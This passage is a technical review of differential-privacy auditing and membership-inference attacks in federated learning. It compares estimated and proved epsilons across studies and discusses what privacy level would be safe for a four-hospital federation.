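Andrew and colleagues first tested their epsilon estimator on single releases with Gaussian noise, where the true epsilon is known. With a million parameters and 1,000 canaries, the estimates averaged 10.0, 2.96 and 0.99 for true epsilons of 10, 3 and 1.

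They then trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on posts from the website Stack Overflow. It had 341,000 participants, with 167 in each of 2,048 rounds, and each participant joined exactly one round. For an attacker who sees every round, the audit used each canary's highest cosine in any round. The estimates were:

| Noise multiplier $z$ | Proved epsilon | Estimate if the attacker sees every round | Estimate if the attacker sees only the final model |
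|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 45,800 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 382 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 0.23 | 30 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

The estimate of 382 is above the proved upper bound of 300, so these figures are not strict lower bounds. They still show a very large difference between the two attackers. A test on handwriting, with 34 participants per round, showed the same pattern. At a stated epsilon of 12, the estimate was 1.5 for an attacker who saw every round and 0.7 for one who saw only the final model.

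### Why the final model hides a phone better than a hospital

The low estimates for the final model are good news for phones, but they depend on each participant joining only one round. The final model contains the noise from all 2,048 rounds and a given canary's update only once. Dividing one update of length $S$ by the accumulated noise gives

$$\mu = \frac{S}{\sqrt{2048}\,zS} = \frac{1}{45z}.$$

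At $z = 0.05$, $\mu$ is about 0.45. With the audit's delta of about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, this gives an epsilon of 2.0, the same as the estimate in the table. (The calculation ignores momentum and changes in the clipping bound.)

If a hospital sent the same update in all 2,048 rounds, the final model alone would reveal as much about its participation as the whole series of models, so hiding the earlier models wouldn't help. Real updates change direction during training, so the final model probably reveals less. But a hospital can't assume that hiding the earlier models will protect it as well as it protects a phone. Andrew and colleagues' estimates also rose sharply when they let canaries join two, four or eight rounds.

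Even the attacker who sees every round has a harder task when the target is a phone than when it is a hospital. The attacker doesn't know which round the phone joined, so it has to search 2,048 rounds for a signal that appears once. This helps explain why the estimated epsilon was only 2.7 when the proved epsilon was 30. If the target is a hospital that joins every round, the attacker can combine the evidence from all the rounds.

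### Audits that come close to the proved limit

*Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of audit by what the attacker can see and influence. A white-box attacker sees the intermediate models. A hidden-state attacker sees only the final model but can influence the inputs during training. A black-box attacker can only plant canaries at the start and observe how the final model responds to them.

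In a four-hospital federation, each hospital has nearly the same access as a white-box attacker. It receives the model in every round and can subtract the previous round's model to recover the noisy average of the updates. Privacy accounting for central noise is based on an attacker who has this information.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stronger audit for white-box attackers. It measures how far each noisy training step points in a canary's direction and adds up the results over the whole run. Two earlier one-run audits lost information by turning each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess. On an image model with a proved epsilon of 8, the earlier audits gave empirical epsilons of 3.3 and 4.7, while the new one gave 6.7. Anyone relying on the 3.3 would have greatly underestimated the leak. However, the model protected single records in pooled data, so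 this wasn't a test of federated learning.

Andrew and colleagues found a similar problem in CANIFE, an earlier audit for federated learning. CANIFE estimated an epsilon of 0.88 for a small image model, but a stronger attack showed that the true epsilon was at least about 1.8. One-run audits can also miss leakage because the canaries interfere with each other, as Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Detectability without Interference*.

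*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026), from Meta, audited a participant-level guarantee with central noise. It tested Private Evolution, a system developed earlier by other researchers, which creates synthetic text instead of training a model on private data. The server publishes 8,192 candidate texts, participants vote for those most similar to their own, and the server sees only a noisy count of the votes. To find out whether a particular user took part, the auditor replaced 64 candidates with texts that this user would probably vote for.

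With about 100 users per round and a proved epsilon of 1.695, the strongest attacks gave these results:

| Canary user | Restaurant and business reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, unchanged candidates | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, best planted candidates | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Artificial user with random strings as text | 1.11 | 1.09 |

Real users leaked much less than the artificial user, whose leakage came closer to the worst case. A hospital's data may also leak less than the proven limit, but an audit with ordinary data can't establish that for an unusual hospital. These results are for vote counts, so the ratios may differ for model updates.

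### The case for large epsilons

Supporters of large epsilons point out that practical attacks often fail at values where the proof guarantees almost nothing. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. Differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows every record except the target, but they consider one who knows only a list of $2n$ candidates, a random half of which are members.

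When an attacker is uncertain about the other records, that uncertainty acts as extra noise. Researchers have found that, for some datasets and a method that picks one answer at random from a fixed list, favouring the better ones, a proved epsilon of 7.5 protects against such an attacker as well as an epsilon of 0.1. The limit on this attacker's accuracy would be 52.5%, compared with more than 99.9% for the worst-case attacker.

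The argument is convincing for large datasets, but the benefit disappears when $n$ is 1, and a federation of four offers little uncertainty. Take an attacker who measures how far the released sums point in the direction of the target's update. Suppose each other participant's contribution in that direction stays the same over 100 rounds, but is unknown to the attacker and has a standard deviation of $0.5S$. At a participant-level epsilon of 5.8:

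| Other participants whose data the attacker doesn't know | Best accuracy of this attack |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 2 hospitals | 68% |
| 10,000 phones | 50.4% |

The two hospitals might help even less in practice. In a large model, their updates may be almost at right angles to the target's update, so they would add little uncertainty in its direction.

Jebreel and colleagues go further and argue that membership inference rarely justifies the accuracy lost to noise. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and asked whether each would work under realistic conditions:

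- Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information used a model that wasn't badly overfitted, meaning that its accuracy was at most 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data.
- Only 12 of 50 used a model within 5% of the best published accuracy.
- In only 16 of 61 could the attacker trust a "member" answer if just 10% of candidates were members.
- Eight of the 13 attacks were expensive, usually because the attacker had to train several extra models.

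No attack met all the conditions at once. The criticism also applies to the four-participant experiments. Nasr and colleagues' AlexNet, for example, was far more overfitted than the review's standard allows. A well-built hospital model might leak much less.

However, the review covers black-box attacks on classifiers, in which the attacker sees only the finished model's predictions, while a participant in federated learning sees much more. Hospitals with few patients may also be unable to avoid overfitting. Having to train extra models is a weak defence against another hospital, which already has the software, similar data and enough computing power to train the original model.

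### The case against large epsilons

Critics reply that many attacks fail because the tests are too easy. According to Aerni and colleagues, researchers often use outdated attacks or don't adapt them to the defence. *Stolen Memories* (2019) had already tested an attack on models with various epsilons and concluded that the practical benefits of large values "cannot be taken for granted". In the NIST genomics contest, de Carvalho Bertoli's attack still beat chance at an epsilon of 200.

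In federated learning, an attacker can also use how the model changes from round to round. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, tested seven attacks that do this. Two of the ten participants protected their records with DP-SGD, adding the noise locally. On CIFAR100, six attacks fell to an AUC of between 0.50 and 0.54, which is close to guessing, but the seventh, SeqMIA, fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. If only the first six had been tested, the defence would have appeared to work.

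It is unclear how much of the 0.81 reflects leakage about single records. Bai and colleagues warn that when only some participants use a defence, their records can behave differently from everyone else's. An attacker may then recognise a defended participant's data as a group, which record-level noise doesn't prevent.

A similar problem arises when participants hold different kinds of data. *CMI* (Zheng and Li, 2023) studies a dishonest server that trains the model to give wrong answers for the records it wants to test. When the target participant trains this model on its own data, the model's answers for members are corrected, while its answers for most non-members stay wrong. Without a defence, the attack was more than 90% accurate.

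DP-SGD worked well against this attack when all participants had similar data. It didn't adequately protect a target that had only some of the classes, because the model still learned which classes those were. For example, if a hospital treats only cancer patients, a server that learns this can rule out everyone without cancer. Central noise wouldn't help either, because the server is the attacker.

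Neither side's evidence shows which epsilon is safe for four hospitals. The case for a large epsilon is strongest when outsiders attack the final model of a large federation. With four hospitals, the attackers are insiders, each hospital joins every round, and only three others help mask its contribution. A large epsilon might still be safe if real updates reveal much less than canaries do, but only a test on realistic data can show that.

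### Is noise better than an unproved defence?

Noise at a large epsilon may still be a useful defence in practice, even if its guarantee is nearly meaningless. Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with five defences that have no privacy proof. All the models were at least 88% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To reach that accuracy, DP-SGD had to use so little noise that its guarantee was meaningless.

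When attacks were adapted to each defence and aimed at vulnerable records, the five unproved defences leaked about ten times as much as earlier tests had suggested. DP-SGD protected records better than any of them at similar accuracy. It had looked worse in earlier comparisons because they used poorly tuned versions that were at most 80% accurate. The models were trained on pooled data, so the result may not hold for participant-level noise in a small federation.

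Some newer defences use features of federated learning. In one, by Bai and colleagues, several participants form a coalition, train on changing subsets of their classes, and add noise that cancels when the server combines their updates. When two of ten participants did this, the seven attacks had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, and the shared model lost about one percentage point of accuracy. In that test, the defence worked much better than DP-SGD against SeqMIA. But because the noise cancels in the average, it can't hide anything from another participant who sees only the average. Any protection against that participant has to come from the changes to training, and a new attack might get around them.

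Sending less information can help a little. One method Duong and colleagues tested has participants share only average image features for each class instead of whole models. With 10 participants, LiRA's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.65, and the proportion of members it found at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 7.6% to 6.5%.

Another approach is to detect attacks instead of preventing them. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a check for active attacks, partly because noise reduces accuracy so much. In its comparison on pooled hospital records from Texas100, a model trained using DP-SGD with an epsilon of 8 had 42% accuracy, and a simple attack on it had an AUC of 0.55. The check can't stop an attacker who only observes, and according to the paper, only differential privacy limits what such an attacker learns.

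### Has anyone audited a federation of four?

None of the closest tests combines four participants, central noise of a known strength and a strong attack:

| Test | Participants per round | What the noise was meant to hide | What the attacker saw | How the test measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseri and colleagues | 4 | A participant (noise strength unclear) | Models from several rounds | Average accuracy of a 2019 attack |
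| Bai and colleagues | 10 | A record, with local noise | Every round | Seven attacks |
| Andrew and colleagues | 34 or 167 | A participant | Every round, or only the final model | Canaries |
| Aketi and colleagues | About 100 | A participant | Noisy vote counts | Canaries |
| Agrawal and colleagues | None (pooled data) | A record | Every training step | Canaries |

One reason for the gap may be that there is rarely a useful model to audit. Participant-level noise made training diverge in the federation of five industrial sites in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, and in the earlier test with five organisations in *CERBERUS*.

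Four hospitals could still check their system before using it on patients. The simplest test, which needs no model training, is to send the server's code the same four artificial updates 10,000 times and measure how much the result varies. This would give the standard deviation of the noise to within about 1.5%, which is precise enough to show whether the code adds as much noise as the privacy calculation assumes.

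A full audit would repeat the training run on artificial data, with and without one canary hospital. Separate runs are practical because a hospital model can be small. Putting 1,000 canaries into a single run would work poorly here because their combined update would be about $32S$ long, while the four real updates add up to at most $4S$. With 100 runs of each kind, the hospitals could estimate $\mu$ to within about 0.3. For 100 rounds, that would easily distinguish the $\mu$ of 1.27 implied by an epsilon of 5.8 from the 12.5 that results from a noise multiplier of 0.8.
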